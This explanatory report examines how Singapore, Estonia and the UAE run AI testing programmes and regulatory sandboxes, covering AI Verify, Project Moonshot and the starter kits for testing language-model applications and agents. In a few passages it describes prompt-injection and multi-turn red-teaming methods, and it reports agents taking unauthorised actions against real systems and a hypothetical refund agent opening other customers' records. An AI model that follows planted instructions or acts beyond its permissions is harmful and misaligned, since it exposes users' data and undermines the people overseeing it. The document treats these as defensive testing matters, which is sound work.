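# Small states as testbeds for AI testing tools and regulatory sandboxes

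## What small-state testbeds are and what is claimed for them

A testbed for artificial intelligence (AI) is a programme, usually public, in which companies and government bodies try out AI systems under supervision, or let specialists test them, before many people depend on them. Singapore, Estonia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) are small countries that run such programmes. Each wants trustworthy AI at home and the investment that may come with it. Singapore and the UAE have also said they want their methods to shape rules and standards abroad.

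In spring 2025, for example, Changi General Hospital, a large public hospital in Singapore, let an outside firm test an AI system that reads colonoscopy and pathology reports. The system picks out eight facts, such as the number and size of polyps, and recommends follow-up based on a US medical task force's guidelines. The hospital wanted to use the system widely without having a person check every summary. It already had an automatic quality score but did not know whether the score agreed with its doctors' judgement.

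SoftServe, a consulting company, ran the system on about 100 anonymised past reports and compared the output with answers prepared by the hospital's experts, checking the facts and the recommendations separately. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025), the work took the two teams around 30 hours. The accuracy figures are confidential, but the published lessons are still useful. One is that the system sometimes gave the right recommendation after getting a fact wrong, which a check of the recommendations alone would have missed. The two teams also thought 100 reports were too few to capture the variation in such documents. The test helped the hospital decide how to check its system, but it does not support general conclusions about medical AI.

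### The main terms

The hospital's system is an *application*, a product built on a model for a particular use. It used a version of Claude, a language model from the American company Anthropic. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are *frontier developers*, which means they train *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

An application can fail in ways that the model alone does not. The AI assistant on HealthHub, a Singaporean health website, turns speech into text, masks personal details, filters harmful content and searches the site before a language model writes an answer. A fault at any of these stages can spoil the result. AIDX Tech, a start-up, tested the assistant for about four weeks and concluded that academic methods often fall short on working products of this kind, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *AIDX x Synapxe* (2025).

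*AI assurance* means testing, auditing and documenting an AI system so that others have grounds to trust claims about it. A *testing toolkit* is the software and written procedures for running predefined tests and reporting the results. Singapore's AI Verify and its later "starter kits" are examples.

A *small state* is a country whose population and home market are too small to set global rules by market weight alone. If the European Union demands a test, companies will run it to keep selling to Europeans, but few would redesign a product to keep their customers in Estonia. There is no agreed population threshold. Pong Soon Wu instead stresses that such countries often depend on larger powers for security, markets and technology, in *The Strategic Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small States* (2025), a commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies.

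### Two kinds of sandbox

"Sandbox" is a troublesome word in this field because governments use it for two quite different services.

In an *assurance sandbox*, specialists test AI systems and the law applies as usual. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox works this way. A company with an AI application expresses interest, and the organisers assess the submission and introduce the company to testing firms. The company picks one after commercial discussions, and the two have three months to finish the tests and write a case study. The company gets the test results, and some publicity when the AI Verify Foundation publishes the case study.

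In a *regulatory sandbox*, an authority supervises the trial of a new product for a limited time, sometimes with exemptions from existing law. The EU's AI Act defines its version as "a controlled framework set up by a competent authority", as quoted in *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) by EPRS, the European Parliament's research service. *AI regulatory sandboxes* by the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, explains that a company and the authority agree on a plan, and the authority then guides the company through unsettled legal questions before the product reaches the market. Abu Dhabi's financial centre goes further and lets young finance companies test products without meeting the full set of rules for financial firms. According to the UAE Government's *Regulatory sandboxes in the UAE*, the possible outcomes of a sandbox include permission to operate, a change in the rules and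 an order to stop.

Testing programmes and regulatory sandboxes are easy to confuse. Andrews's *Singapore offers potential blueprint for AI sandbox initiatives* calls Singapore's testing programme a "regulatory sandbox" and compares it with a US Senate bill that would give companies exceptions from federal rules in return for taking part. Singapore's programme offers no such exceptions, though the country does have a regulatory sandbox for financial technology, as Andrews notes. A company that mistook a good test report for legal protection could face unexpected costs, since Singapore's data protection law and ordinary claims for damages still apply to it.

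The difference matters just as much to a government that wants to build a sandbox. An assurance sandbox needs competent testers and willing customers, and the Singaporean agency IMDA was able to open its Global AI Assurance Sandbox without a new statute. A regulatory sandbox needs an authority with legal powers and, if it is to grant exemptions, a law that allows them. The two types' results also need different measures, because tested applications and temporary licences are different achievements and a combined total would not be meaningful.

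### Singapore, Estonia and the UAE

Singapore relies mainly on voluntary frameworks and tools. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) produces most of them, some through its not-for-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation. The separate Singapore AI Safety Institute tests AI models for safety risks. Allen, Loo and Luna Campoverde (2025), in *Governing intelligence*, found no general AI law in the country and no sign that one was coming. They call the approach "quasi-regulatory", meaning the government steers companies without binding them, and attribute it partly to Singapore's position between the United States and China. They add that the government can legislate quickly when it wants to. Companies presumably consider this when they decide whether to follow a voluntary framework. A country with a slower or weaker legislature might therefore copy the framework and get less compliance.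 *Governing intelligence* leaves open whether the approach would work in societies of a different size.

Estonia, with about 1.4 million people, is known for its digital public services. Its courts use AI for transcription and for anonymising documents, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Estonia AI Justice Atlas* (2026). The EU AI Act binds Estonia, so its government has much less freedom than Singapore's to set its own approach. One of Estonia's two relevant schemes is an AI Testbed that the Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs is setting up. It combines legal advice with technical testing and is free for public agencies and smaller companies. *Estonia Launches AI Testbed to Support Safe, Trustworthy Development* (Werner, 2026) reported that trials under real-world conditions were due to begin in the second half of 2026.

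The other Estonian scheme comes from the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications, which is preparing a framework for exemptions from the law. ComplexDiscovery's *Estonia opens Latitude59 with sandbox framework for legal exemptions* reports that ministers presented it in May 2026 as a competitive advantage over countries that offer only advice. The framework's use for AI is limited because Estonia can set aside its own statutes but not, on its own, an EU regulation. The National Audit Office of Estonia's *Overview of the development of AI solutions in public sector organisations* (2025) found that the regulatory difficulties of public bodies came mainly from data protection rules, many of which are European. Some Estonian hopes for influence are more modest. The Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* presents a planned test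 site for drones at sea as a possible *regional* advantage.

In the UAE the state itself licenses trials and plans to certify AI systems, meaning it would formally recognise that a system has passed a set of tests. A 2018 federal law lets the cabinet grant temporary licences for new technologies, and the Regulations Lab, or RegLab, has handled them since January 2019. Licensed products include self-driving vehicles and electric cargo aircraft. In May 2026 the country's Cyber Security Council, the American network company Cisco and a firm named Open Innovation AI announced a National AI Test and Validation Lab. The lab will check models, applications and AI agents (systems that take actions to complete tasks with little supervision) against Emirati cybersecurity policies and global standards, according to Open Innovation AI (2026). Digital Watch's *UAE launches national AI security lab for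 certification and cyber resilience* reports that the lab is in Abu Dhabi and covers both government and private systems.

The UAE is a borderline small state because it has only about 11 million people but is rich and has its own AI developers. One is Core42, part of the Emirati group G42, which works with the Cyber Security Council and Microsoft on software security, according to Al Bayan's *مجلس الأمن السيبراني و"Core42" و"مايكروسوفت" تعزز أمن البرمجيات* (2026). The country's wealth makes its influence hard to interpret. A large AI company that accepted an Emirati test might do so because the test is good or because it wants Emirati customers and capital. Having developers at home also creates a conflict of interest. Open Innovation AI, a partner in the lab, has launched a cybersecurity model with the council that set up the lab, according to Al Bayan's *إطلاق نموذج ذكاء اصطناعي متقدم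 للأمن السيبراني خلال «جيسيك»* (2026).

### Chronology, 2019 to October 2026

For Singapore's releases up to 2025, the news page of the AI Verify Foundation gives the sequence. The main events in the three countries are these:

- 2019: Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework; the UAE's RegLab.
- 2020: second edition of the Model Framework, from IMDA.
- 2022: AI Verify, a testing framework and toolkit.
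- 2023 and 2024: the AI Verify Foundation; a first crosswalk (a document matching one framework's requirements to another's) with the US standards institute NIST; the Generative AI Evaluation Sandbox; the Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI; Project Moonshot.
- February 2025: the Global AI Assurance Pilot.
- May 2025: the pilot's findings; a second crosswalk with NIST.
- July 2025: the Global AI Assurance Sandbox.
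- January 2026: the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI; a starter kit for testing applications built on language models.
- February 2026: Estonia's AI Testbed.
- April 2026: a Singaporean proposal for an international testing standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, the subject of Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*.
- May 2026: the UAE's National AI Test and Validation Lab; Singapore's plan to accredit testing firms, which the minister announced on 18 May, according to EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026).
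- 12 June 2026: a memorandum between Singapore and Microsoft on testing frontier models, on which Lee (2026) reported in *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*.
- 14 October 2026: a starter kit for testing AI agents and the first five accredited testers, both covered by Chee (2026), in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*; a security taskforce, covered in AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026); and a memorandum with Anthropic, covered by Koh (2026), in *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models*.

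### The claim in four links

Officials and commentators tend to each make only part of the case for these programmes. The UAE government wants RegLab to create projects that regulators worldwide can adopt. Singapore set up the AI Verify Foundation to shape international AI standards, and Andrews reported that the country's digital minister, Josephine Teo, hopes "soft" standards from the testing programme will become the basis of formal ones. Chee described Singapore's newest tools as part of an effort to build a global reputation as an AI safety testbed. Wu's commentary for RSIS makes the strongest claim, that small states already shape global norms, and cites AI Verify as an example. Most of these statements describe ambitions, and Wu lists initiatives but gives no case of another government changing course because of one.

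Put together, the pieces make a claim with four links:

1. The tools work: they find faults that matter.
2. Organisations use them.
3. Larger jurisdictions adopt them.
4. Frontier developers change what they do.

Even the first claim, that a testing tool works, needs evidence. After testing the HealthHub assistant, AIDX Tech warned that a safety score of 4.9 out of 5 could still hide a critical risk if nobody had settled what counts as safe enough. A tool that works may also go unused. The Changi test depended on busy specialists to write the correct answers, and the hospital would have needed more of their time to test each later improvement. Running the checks routinely would have required either substantial integration work or extra steps for staff.

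There is evidence of use, though on a small scale. The 2025 pilot paired 16 testing firms with 17 organisations, according to the official release on PR Newswire. By May 2026 the programme had tested 30 applications in 14 sectors, The Edge Singapore reported. But a bank or hospital can use a Singaporean test without any foreign government noticing. Derek Ho of Mastercard told Andrews that he valued Singapore's attention to NIST and to international standards because it let his company apply the same controls in many countries. On his account, Singapore's approach appeals to a multinational partly because it follows what larger bodies have already written.

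Adoption by a large jurisdiction would not necessarily affect the frontier developers either. A government could require hospitals and banks to test their applications without regulating how the underlying models are trained. The published suggestions at Changi concerned the hospital's prompts, the output format and the role of human reviewers. Anthropic, whose model did the reading, did not have to do anything.

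A later step can also happen without an earlier one. A government might adopt a well-known toolkit that misses serious faults, and a frontier developer might change a practice after talking to Singapore directly, with no larger government involved. The memoranda with Microsoft and Anthropic provide a channel for such talks. According to Koh, Anthropic has so far pledged to hold technical exchanges with the Singaporean government to evaluate its models.

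## Deciding what a small state can usefully test

A planner has to begin with what a small country can do better than a large one. Advocates of small states as test sites argue that these countries have few regulators to coordinate, can revise their methods quickly, often have good digital infrastructure and a trusting public, and may be acceptable to both the United States and China. Each argument has some merit, but the countries they describe differ greatly, and the Cayman Islands cannot do everything that Singapore can.

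### What smallness offers

In *When the framework doesn't fit*, Deasey-Weinstein, who leads the AI strand of the Cayman Islands' digital strategy, says the islands have 89,000 people and their government can get every relevant decision-maker into one room. This helps with testing because a single AI system, such as one that gives medical advice, may concern a health ministry, a data protection office and a consumer regulator. The Portulans Institute's *Small States, Big Signals* (2026) makes a similar case for small states in general, where fewer bodies can block a reform than in a large federal system.

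A small state may not have anyone who can test an AI system, though. Deasey-Weinstein's government has a small civil service and no dedicated AI regulator, so she wants existing regulators to take on the work. Shareef, a former technology minister of the Maldives, writes in *The real test of AI governance isn't in Brussels* that data protection authorities in small island states have one to five technical staff, compared with hundreds in Europe. He does not expect the smallest island countries ever to manage an audit of a frontier model by themselves, and recommends regional testing bodies instead. Singapore is better placed, with about 4,500 AI practitioners according to Chris Chen, an angel investor writing in Asia Times. The Portulans Institute concedes that small size speeds up coordination only where the public administration is already capable.

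The second argument is speed. Deasey-Weinstein writes that Cayman can pilot an approach, test it and revise it within months. The Portulans Institute adds that a new service soon reaches a large share of a small population, and that complaints pass through fewer layers of officials before reaching policymakers.

But a large share of a small population is still a small number of people. If a fault affects one user in a million and every Estonian used the service once, the expected number of cases would be between one and two, compared with about 450 if everyone in the European Union did the same. A small state will find common faults quickly, but it has to test for rare ones deliberately because it cannot rely on ordinary use to reveal them.

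The small market also limits what a government can demand. Shareef calls a small state's contract "a rounding error to a global supplier". Chen is more hopeful and compares Singapore with Underwriters Laboratories, founded in Chicago in 1894, which tested other companies' electrical products. Its mark became a practical requirement for selling them in the United States. The comparison rather weakens his case, because manufacturers wanted the mark to reach American customers, and a Singaporean mark offers no comparable market unless foreign buyers or regulators start asking for it.

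Estonia is the clearest example of the infrastructure argument. Its residents have a national digital identity, and its agencies exchange data through a shared system called X-Road, so a tester can in principle examine an application together with the actual public registers it will use. The Portulans Institute reports that Singapore came third and Estonia thirteenth in the 2025 Network Readiness Index, but warns that such rankings can make small economies look better than they are because they divide many indicators by population or GDP.

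The models that run on this infrastructure mostly come from abroad. In 2025, RSIS quoted a developer in the region asking, "What if the Western powers decide to turn their models off?" In June 2026 Anthropic took its most capable models offline for all users and was negotiating with the US government to restore them, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. A hospital that had just finished testing a chatbot built on such a model would have had to stop using it or test a replacement. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, advises countries to keep a mix of suppliers, according to AsiaOne's *Choose value over origin* (2026). A testbed can help by running the same tests on an application with each of two models.

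Chen credits Singapore with 40 years of predictable regulation, low corruption and courts that foreign companies rely on. These are reasons to trust the government, but that trust does not automatically extend to AI. Teo herself said that people walk into a building confident that someone has checked it, but nobody is sure that AI products have been properly tested.

The more awkward objection is that the host government also wants the tested companies' money. Google has committed over US$850 million to Singapore, RSIS reported, and Amazon Web Services is investing a further S$12 billion by 2028. The state fund GIC has invested in Anthropic. Yew (2026) reports in *Amid US-China tech rivalry, Singapore wants to be open to both* that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong wants foreign companies to showcase their technologies in Singapore as well as test them there. Chen, who runs a start-up accelerator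 in Singapore, says approvingly that the country is "selling" legitimacy to the French developer Mistral while buying its models.

When the tested companies help write the published case studies, a buyer abroad cannot easily rule out that Singapore has softened a test result, though none of this shows that it has. A government that wants to be believed could publish failures as well as successes and keep its investment agency out of decisions about what to publish.

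### Acceptability to the United States and China

Some evidence supports Singapore's claim to be acceptable to both China and the United States. The Chinese companies Pony.ai and WeRide are running self-driving trials there, and the American company Waymo plans to start a commercial service in 2028. Yew also reported that IMDA and a Chinese state institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, had finished matching their AI governance frameworks by November 2026, as IMDA and NIST had done earlier. Euronews (2025) reported that a Singaporean conference on AI safety research in April 2025 drew representatives of OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and officials from the United States and China. The conference produced a joint list of research priorities.

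Tran (2026) describes in *Brokerage in the Black Box* how this would give a small state influence. Nobody can fully explain why a large AI model produces a given output, and rival powers cannot credibly check each other's systems. Governments and companies therefore rely instead on audits, certificates and disclosure rules, which a country trusted by both sides can supply. Tran calls Singapore's version "selective alignment", meaning that it works with the United States, China and the EU on separate tasks without committing itself permanently to any of them. Data rules and AI standards suit this approach because a government can adapt them to a new partner more cheaply than South Korea can move a chip factory.

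Tran explains well why a broker would be useful, but gives less evidence that Singapore has become one. Tran argues that Singaporean certificates gain regional authority because so much of South-East Asia's data and cloud traffic runs through the country. But Indonesian data can pass through Singapore without Indonesian regulators accepting Singaporean tests, and Tran names no regulator that has accepted one. Tran acknowledges that the paper compares only three countries, leaves out the UAE and does not offer a full causal theory.

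A broker also cannot compel anyone. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined the rules of jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Almost none of the bodies set up to evaluate AI had the power to act on their findings, and no jurisdiction outside the EU placed a binding evaluation duty on model developers. Schwab and colleagues think such countries can still build the practical systems that support international agreements, a more modest job than writing the agreements.

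Even that job depends on the great powers tolerating it. *‘Can’t have it both ways’* (2026), a Reuters report that The Business Times carried in August, describes a draft American letter to 35 governments. The draft warned that countries could not belong to both Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on AI supply chains, and rival initiatives. It did not name China, which had launched its own AI cooperation organisation in July. Reuters could not establish when Washington would send the letter or whether the wording might change first. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2026), says that Singapore and the UAE both took part in the first Pax Silica summit. China then invited Singapore to join its organisation, and in September MDDI told parliament that the government was still considering the invitation.

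Wong said that Singapore can "make a good living" between the powers if they do not collide (Low, 2026, *Singapore can 'make a good living' in a multipolar world*). The political scientist Chong Ja Ian is more doubtful. In *Le dilemme de Singapour* (2026), he compares the city with Vienna and Helsinki in the Cold War and warns that it may have to choose a side.

A testbed is probably safest if it brokers agreement on technical matters and leaves memberships to diplomats. Singapore's mapping exercise with China went ahead three months after the American draft became public. Lee (2026) reports in *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* that Tan Kiat How, a Singaporean minister, named evaluation and incident reporting as areas where countries with different rules can still agree.

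### Choosing a niche

The largest choice is whether to test models or applications. The case for testing models is that some dangers arise in training and pass into every product built on the model. Schwab and colleagues cite help with biological weapons and offensive hacking, and point out that no single application reveals these dangers. A country that tested only hospital chatbots would miss them.

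The case for testing applications is that someone nearby can act on the result. A hospital can rewrite its prompts or add a human check the same week, whereas the developer of the underlying model is in California or Hangzhou and may not reply. Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that countries without frontier developers cannot steer how such companies train their models, because the US government will protect the companies from any foreign rule that becomes burdensome. He recommends that these countries focus on how people use AI. Schwab and colleagues review another argument, that demands about models may not change the models because a developer may be able to sell the same one everywhere and change only the paperwork for each market. Others reply that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, which would be costly to customise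 for each market. Either way, such demands are better left to a market of the EU's size.

Singapore's emphasis on applications fits what its ministers say they want from AI. Tan said the country aims to excel at turning AI's capabilities into economic and social value. Teo is working with companies on voluntary "nutrition labels" that would describe an application's purpose and limits. Singapore's AI Safety Institute also tests models, but most of the country's public programmes concern the products that local companies and agencies run.

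A small state must also decide how many sectors to test in. Testing in one sector lets a small team learn its rules and reuse its experts, and after testing ten hospital systems the team can draw some conclusions about hospital systems in general. Testing in many sectors shows which problems recur across them and brings in more companies. The Portulans Institute praises Singapore for concentrating its wider AI policy on a few fields, such as finance, logistics and public services. Singapore's testing programme is much broader, with only about two applications per sector by May 2026. That is enough to improve a general testing method but not to establish how reliable AI is in any one sector. A country with fewer testers than Singapore would do better to start with one sector, preferably one where a regulator already has experts.

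The choice of language deserves more thought than it usually gets. English tests are plentiful, so another set from a small state adds little. A planner should look for a language that many people speak, that other testers neglect and in which the country can find fluent reviewers. Arabic is an obvious candidate for the UAE. Estonian has only about a million speakers, but Estonia's public services need the tests and nobody else is likely to produce them. Singapore is probably interested in Asian languages partly because of its own population, whose official languages are English, Malay, Mandarin and Tamil, and partly because of trade. Wong offers the country to foreign companies as a base for expansion into South-East Asia, where they will need products that work in Thai or Vietnamese. Singapore has to find reviewers abroad for some of these languages, as it did for a multilingual red teaming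 challenge in which people from several Asian countries tried to make AI models misbehave.

The last choice is whether to test chatbots or agents. A tester can judge a chatbot by reading its answers, and many organisations already have one. Agents are harder to test because the tester must check what the system did as well as what it wrote, and because they can do damage during the test. Schwab and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen cases, in ten evaluation runs, of agents taking unauthorised action against real systems or people. A testbed for agents therefore needs copies of payment systems and databases that the agent cannot leave, and staff who can stop it. A new testbed should learn on chatbots first but soon move to agents, because companies are doing the same and tests of chatbots alone will lose their value. Singapore took roughly this route, with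 guidance on generative AI in 2024 and on agents in 2026.

### When a result holds elsewhere

Deasey-Weinstein wants the world to treat small states as sources of practical evidence. Whether a foreign government can use that evidence depends on how the testers report it.

Take an invented example. A chatbot fails on 1% of English prompts and 6% of Thai prompts. The overall failure rate is each language's rate multiplied by its share of the prompts, added together:

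| Share of prompts | From English | From Thai | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% English, 10% Thai | 0.9 points | 0.6 points | 1.5% |
| 40% English, 60% Thai | 0.4 points | 3.6 points | 4.0% |

The chatbot is the same in both rows. If a country with the first mix published only "1.5%", it would badly mislead a country with the second. Publishing the rate for each language would let anyone work out the figure for their own population. Testers should therefore publish results by subgroup, such as language, age or type of question, and the number of prompts in each.

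A test that copies the mix of the home population may contain very few cases from the group that interests a foreign reader. With 1,000 prompts in the 90/10 mix, only 100 are in Thai, and a 6% failure rate means six failures. The true Thai rate could plausibly be between about 2% and 13%, which puts the second country's overall rate between roughly 1.7% and 8%, even if the English figure is exact. With 500 Thai prompts and 30 failures, the range for Thai narrows to about 4% to 8.5%. For its results to be useful abroad, a testbed should include more cases from small groups than their share of the home population would suggest.

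Reweighting works only if the failure rate within each group is the same from one country to the next. It may differ because people in the same group may ask about different things. Thai speakers in Singapore may ask about work permits, for example, while those in Bangkok ask about pensions. A change to the system, such as a new model or a different filter, can also alter every rate in the table.

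Reweighting cannot correct for differences in laws and institutions. A chatbot that explains Singapore's housing rules perfectly would give wrong answers in Thailand, and the Singaporean test would mark those answers as correct. The system at Changi General Hospital recommends follow-up according to American guidelines, so a hospital that follows other guidelines would need new reference answers before it could use the test. An Estonian application may be reliable because it draws on verified public registers through X-Road. The Dominican Republic has begun to build a comparable data exchange, but in a country without one, the same application would depend on what its users typed in. Safeguards also differ. An error that a specialist catches in a well-staffed hospital may reach the patient in a clinic with no specialist, even if the software fails equally often in both places.

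In these cases, another country can borrow the list of faults the testers looked for, their way of choosing test cases and their criteria for failure. But it will have to write its own correct answers and run the test again.

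## Building a testing toolkit

Singapore's testing tools cover different kinds of AI. AI Verify began with what officials now call "traditional AI", meaning models that sort cases into categories or predict a number, such as the risk that a borrower will default. Project Moonshot is for language models. The two starter kits are written guides, one for applications built on language models and one for agents.

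### AI Verify

AI Verify consists of a checklist and a software package. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*, the checklist divides eleven principles into desired outcomes, the processes that should produce them, and evidence that the company followed those processes. Under transparency, for instance, one outcome is that users learn about the system's purpose and limits. One process for achieving this is to write a policy on communicating with consumers, and the evidence is the policy document.

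| Principle | What the company should be able to show | Process checks | Software test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | People affected by the system get suitable information about it | 15 | No |
| Explainability | The company can identify the factors behind a decision | 1 | Yes |
| Reproducibility | The system gives consistent results that others can replicate | 10 | No |
| Safety | The company has assessed and reduced the risk of harm | 17 | No |
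| Security | The system resists unauthorised access and tampering | 14 | No |
| Robustness | The system copes with attacks and unexpected inputs | 10 | Yes |
| Fairness | The system does not discriminate unintentionally | 6 | Yes |
| Data governance | The company manages the quality, origin and legality of its data | 4 | No |
| Accountability | Someone in the organisation answers for the system | 14 | No |
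| Human agency and oversight | People can step in and take control | 9 | No |
| Inclusive growth, societal and environmental well-being | The system benefits people and the planet | 6 | No |

The 2022 pilot of AI Verify covered eight principles, according to the OECD's *Singapore's A.I.Verify builds trust through transparency*. By 2023 it covered eleven, with 85 checks. The current version has 106 checks and has covered generative AI since May 2025. Safety checks rose from 9 to 17, while fairness checks fell from 10 to 6.

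A "yes" on the checklist means the company has a document to support its answer. A bank could truthfully tick every fairness box and still run a biased model, so the software tests are an important complement. They cover only three principles, and the AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features* explains what each test computes.

The *fairness* test needs a dataset that includes the right answers. The software splits the cases by a sensitive feature such as gender, calculates an error rate for each group and reports the gap. Suppose a lender's model wrongly predicts default for 12 of every 100 women who would have repaid, and for 8 of every 100 such men. The false positive rates are 12% and 8%, a gap of four percentage points. The company can choose among eight measures, which form four mirror-image pairs (a gap in false positives is also a gap in true negatives). If the groups default at different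 rates, an imperfect model generally cannot close all these gaps at once. The company therefore has to decide which errors matter most, and an unscrupulous one could pick the measure that makes its model look fairest.

The *explainability* test estimates how much each input affects the predictions. One method, Shapley values from game theory, compares the model's predictions with and without each input, across different combinations of the other inputs, and averages the differences. A simpler method sets one input, such as income, to the same value for every applicant, averages the predictions, and repeats this for other values. This can create unrealistic applicants, such as a person with a tiny income and an enormous mortgage, so the toolkit also includes a method that measures only the effect of small changes around realistic values.

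To test *robustness*, the software alters the test data and measures how far the model's accuracy falls. For tabular data, it uses a "boundary attack", which searches for small changes to a case that flip the prediction. For images, it adds blur or noise.

The results go into a report. The AI Verify Foundation's 71-page *AI Verify Sample Report* (2023) describes a mock credit-risk model at an invented company. Of the 85 process checks, the company answered "yes" to 32, "no" to 29 and "not applicable" to 24. The report lists the missing processes under each principle, recommends improvements and charts the results of the three software tests. The largest fairness gap between the two gender groups is four percentage points, and accuracy drops from 50% on the original data to 26% on the altered data.

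The sample also shows how carefully such reports must be read. Its summary page records three out of three tests "successfully run", which only means that the software finished. The text includes a warning about the fall in accuracy but no comment on the original 50%, which is what a coin toss would achieve on a yes-or-no question. Gender and race appear among the factors that influence the model's credit decisions, and the advice below the chart is to consider sharing the factors with stakeholders. There is no overall pass mark. At the launch, the Ministry of Communications and Information's *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022) warned that AI Verify did not define ethical standards or guarantee that a tested system was safe or free from bias.

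### Project Moonshot

AI Verify's software was little help in testing chatbots. In 2023 it supported only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers (AI Verify Foundation, *AI Verify Primer*, 2023). A chatbot writes free text, and a question may have many good answers. IMDA launched Moonshot in May 2024 to combine two ways of testing such systems, benchmarks and red teaming (IMDA, *Singapore Launches Project Moonshot*, 2024).

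A benchmark is like an exam, with set questions and a marking scheme. The AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* walks the user through a typical run:

1. The tester connects Moonshot to a model or application over the internet and enters an access key.
2. The tester picks a "cookbook", a collection of tests for a risk such as the disclosure of private data.
3. If the tests need a second language model to judge the answers, the tester connects that too. The guide uses OpenAI's GPT-4o.
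4. The tester chooses how many prompts to send and starts the run.
5. Moonshot produces a report with a grade from A to E, and a file containing every prompt, answer and evaluation.

Each cookbook contains "recipes". A recipe has a dataset of prompts, usually with correct answers, and a metric for scoring the responses. It may also have a template that rewords the prompts and a scale that turns the score into a grade. The AI Verify Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a sample true-or-false item on whether nasi lemak is an Indian dish of coconut rice with braised chicken. The correct answer is "false", and a simple program can mark the response.

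Longer answers are harder to mark. A program that counts matching words will penalise "couch" where the expected answer has "sofa". A language model can compare meanings instead, or break an answer into separate claims and check each one. Suppose a chatbot makes five claims about a refund policy, four of them correct, and a full answer would contain eight correct claims. Its precision is 4/5, or 80%, and its completeness is 4/8, or 50%. A tester who reported only precision would not show that the chatbot left out half of the policy.

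The grades need as much care as the scores. In a data-disclosure test, Moonshot counts how often the application refuses to reveal information, and a higher rate earns a better grade. In a toxicity recipe from the AI Verify Foundation's *moonshot-data*, a lower score is better, and anything from 0 to 19 earns an A. If that score is the percentage of toxic answers, an application could give toxic answers to almost a fifth of the prompts and still get an A. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *aiverify-moonshot*, a recipe without a grading scale produces no grade.

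In red teaming, the tester adapts each hostile prompt to the last answer instead of working from fixed questions. Moonshot lets a person send the same prompt to several applications at once. The AI Verify Foundation's *Quick Start Guide* lists three aids: attack modules that generate hostile prompts automatically, templates that reword a prompt, and "context strategies" that add the earlier conversation to the next message. Context strategies are useful because an application may refuse a request at first but comply after a long conversation. The foundation's *moonshot-cicd* describes a newer version with automated red-teaming agents that testers can adapt to their own application.

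### The Starter Kit for language-model applications

Moonshot runs tests, but a company still has to decide which ones it needs and what score is good enough. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) described a related gap in the research, which mostly evaluated models in isolation and gave developers little help evaluating whole applications. IMDA responded with the Starter Kit, a guide to the entire process.

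IMDA published a draft in May 2025 and invited comments for four weeks. Its title was *Starter Kit for Safety Testing of LLM-Based Applications* (LLM stands for large language model), and it covered four risks:

- hallucination, meaning false or invented answers
- undesirable content, such as hate speech or help with crime
- disclosure of sensitive data
- vulnerability to adversarial prompts, which try to override the application's safeguards

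Moonshot had seven baseline tests to go with the draft, according to FutureCIO's *IMDA unveils world's first guidelines for safety testing of LLM-based applications*.

The final version, IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), came out in January after more than 60 companies gave feedback. It adds a fifth risk, bias in decision making. Its omission from the draft was a significant gap, since a company can easily use a language model to rank job applicants. IMDA recommends comparing outcomes across groups and changing one detail of a case, such as the applicant's gender, to see whether the model's recommendation changes. The final version also widens the first risk to "hallucination and inaccuracy" and puts reliability in the title.

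The kit has three steps. First, before testing, the company identifies the relevant risks and sets a threshold for each, so that it cannot adjust the thresholds to fit the results. For illegal content and topics such as self-harm, IMDA recommends a "hard gate" of zero failures on the benchmark. For other risks, the company can compare the application with a human worker, a competing product or its own previous version. IMDA gives no universal pass mark because a medical chatbot needs to be more accurate than one that writes poems.

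In the second step, the company tests the application's outputs and then its components, such as the filters and the search system. For example, a chatbot might retrieve an irrelevant document and still give the right answer, but it would then probably fail on the next question. To test for a hidden attack, the tester plants instructions in a web page or file, asks an innocent question that leads the application to read it, and checks whether the application follows the planted instructions.

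In the third step, the company compares the results with its thresholds and reads the individual failures. If it then changes a threshold, it should document the evidence for doing so. IMDA also recommends retesting after any significant change to the application.

The kit's guidance was more complete than its tests. The kit names ten core or reference benchmarks, but in January only two were available in Moonshot. IMDA was still developing all five that concerned Singapore or South-East Asia, even though a small state can add most through local tests. The Foundation's FAQ page now describes Moonshot as implementing core benchmarks for all five risks. It is unclear what this means for bias and data leakage, because IMDA explained in the kit that generic benchmarks suit neither.

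### Testing agents

IMDA acknowledged in January that agents would need different testing methods. An agent can reach the right result in an unacceptable way, as several incidents in 2026 showed. The Starter Kit for Testing Agentic Systems, which IMDA released on 14 October 2026, therefore covers how an agent reaches a result as well as the result itself. Chee reports that testers check which tools the agent used, what information it accessed, what it decided, and whether it stayed within its permissions and the safeguards worked. According to AsiaOne, the four steps are to identify risks, design tests, analyse the results and activity logs, and keep monitoring and retesting.

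Suppose a hypothetical agent handles refunds for a shop. In 50 trial runs it pays the correct amount 46 times, so it scores 92% on a test that checks only results. But in 5 of those 46 runs it also opens another customer's records, which the shop can see in the logs but not in its payments. Only 41 runs, or 82%, are acceptable from start to finish.

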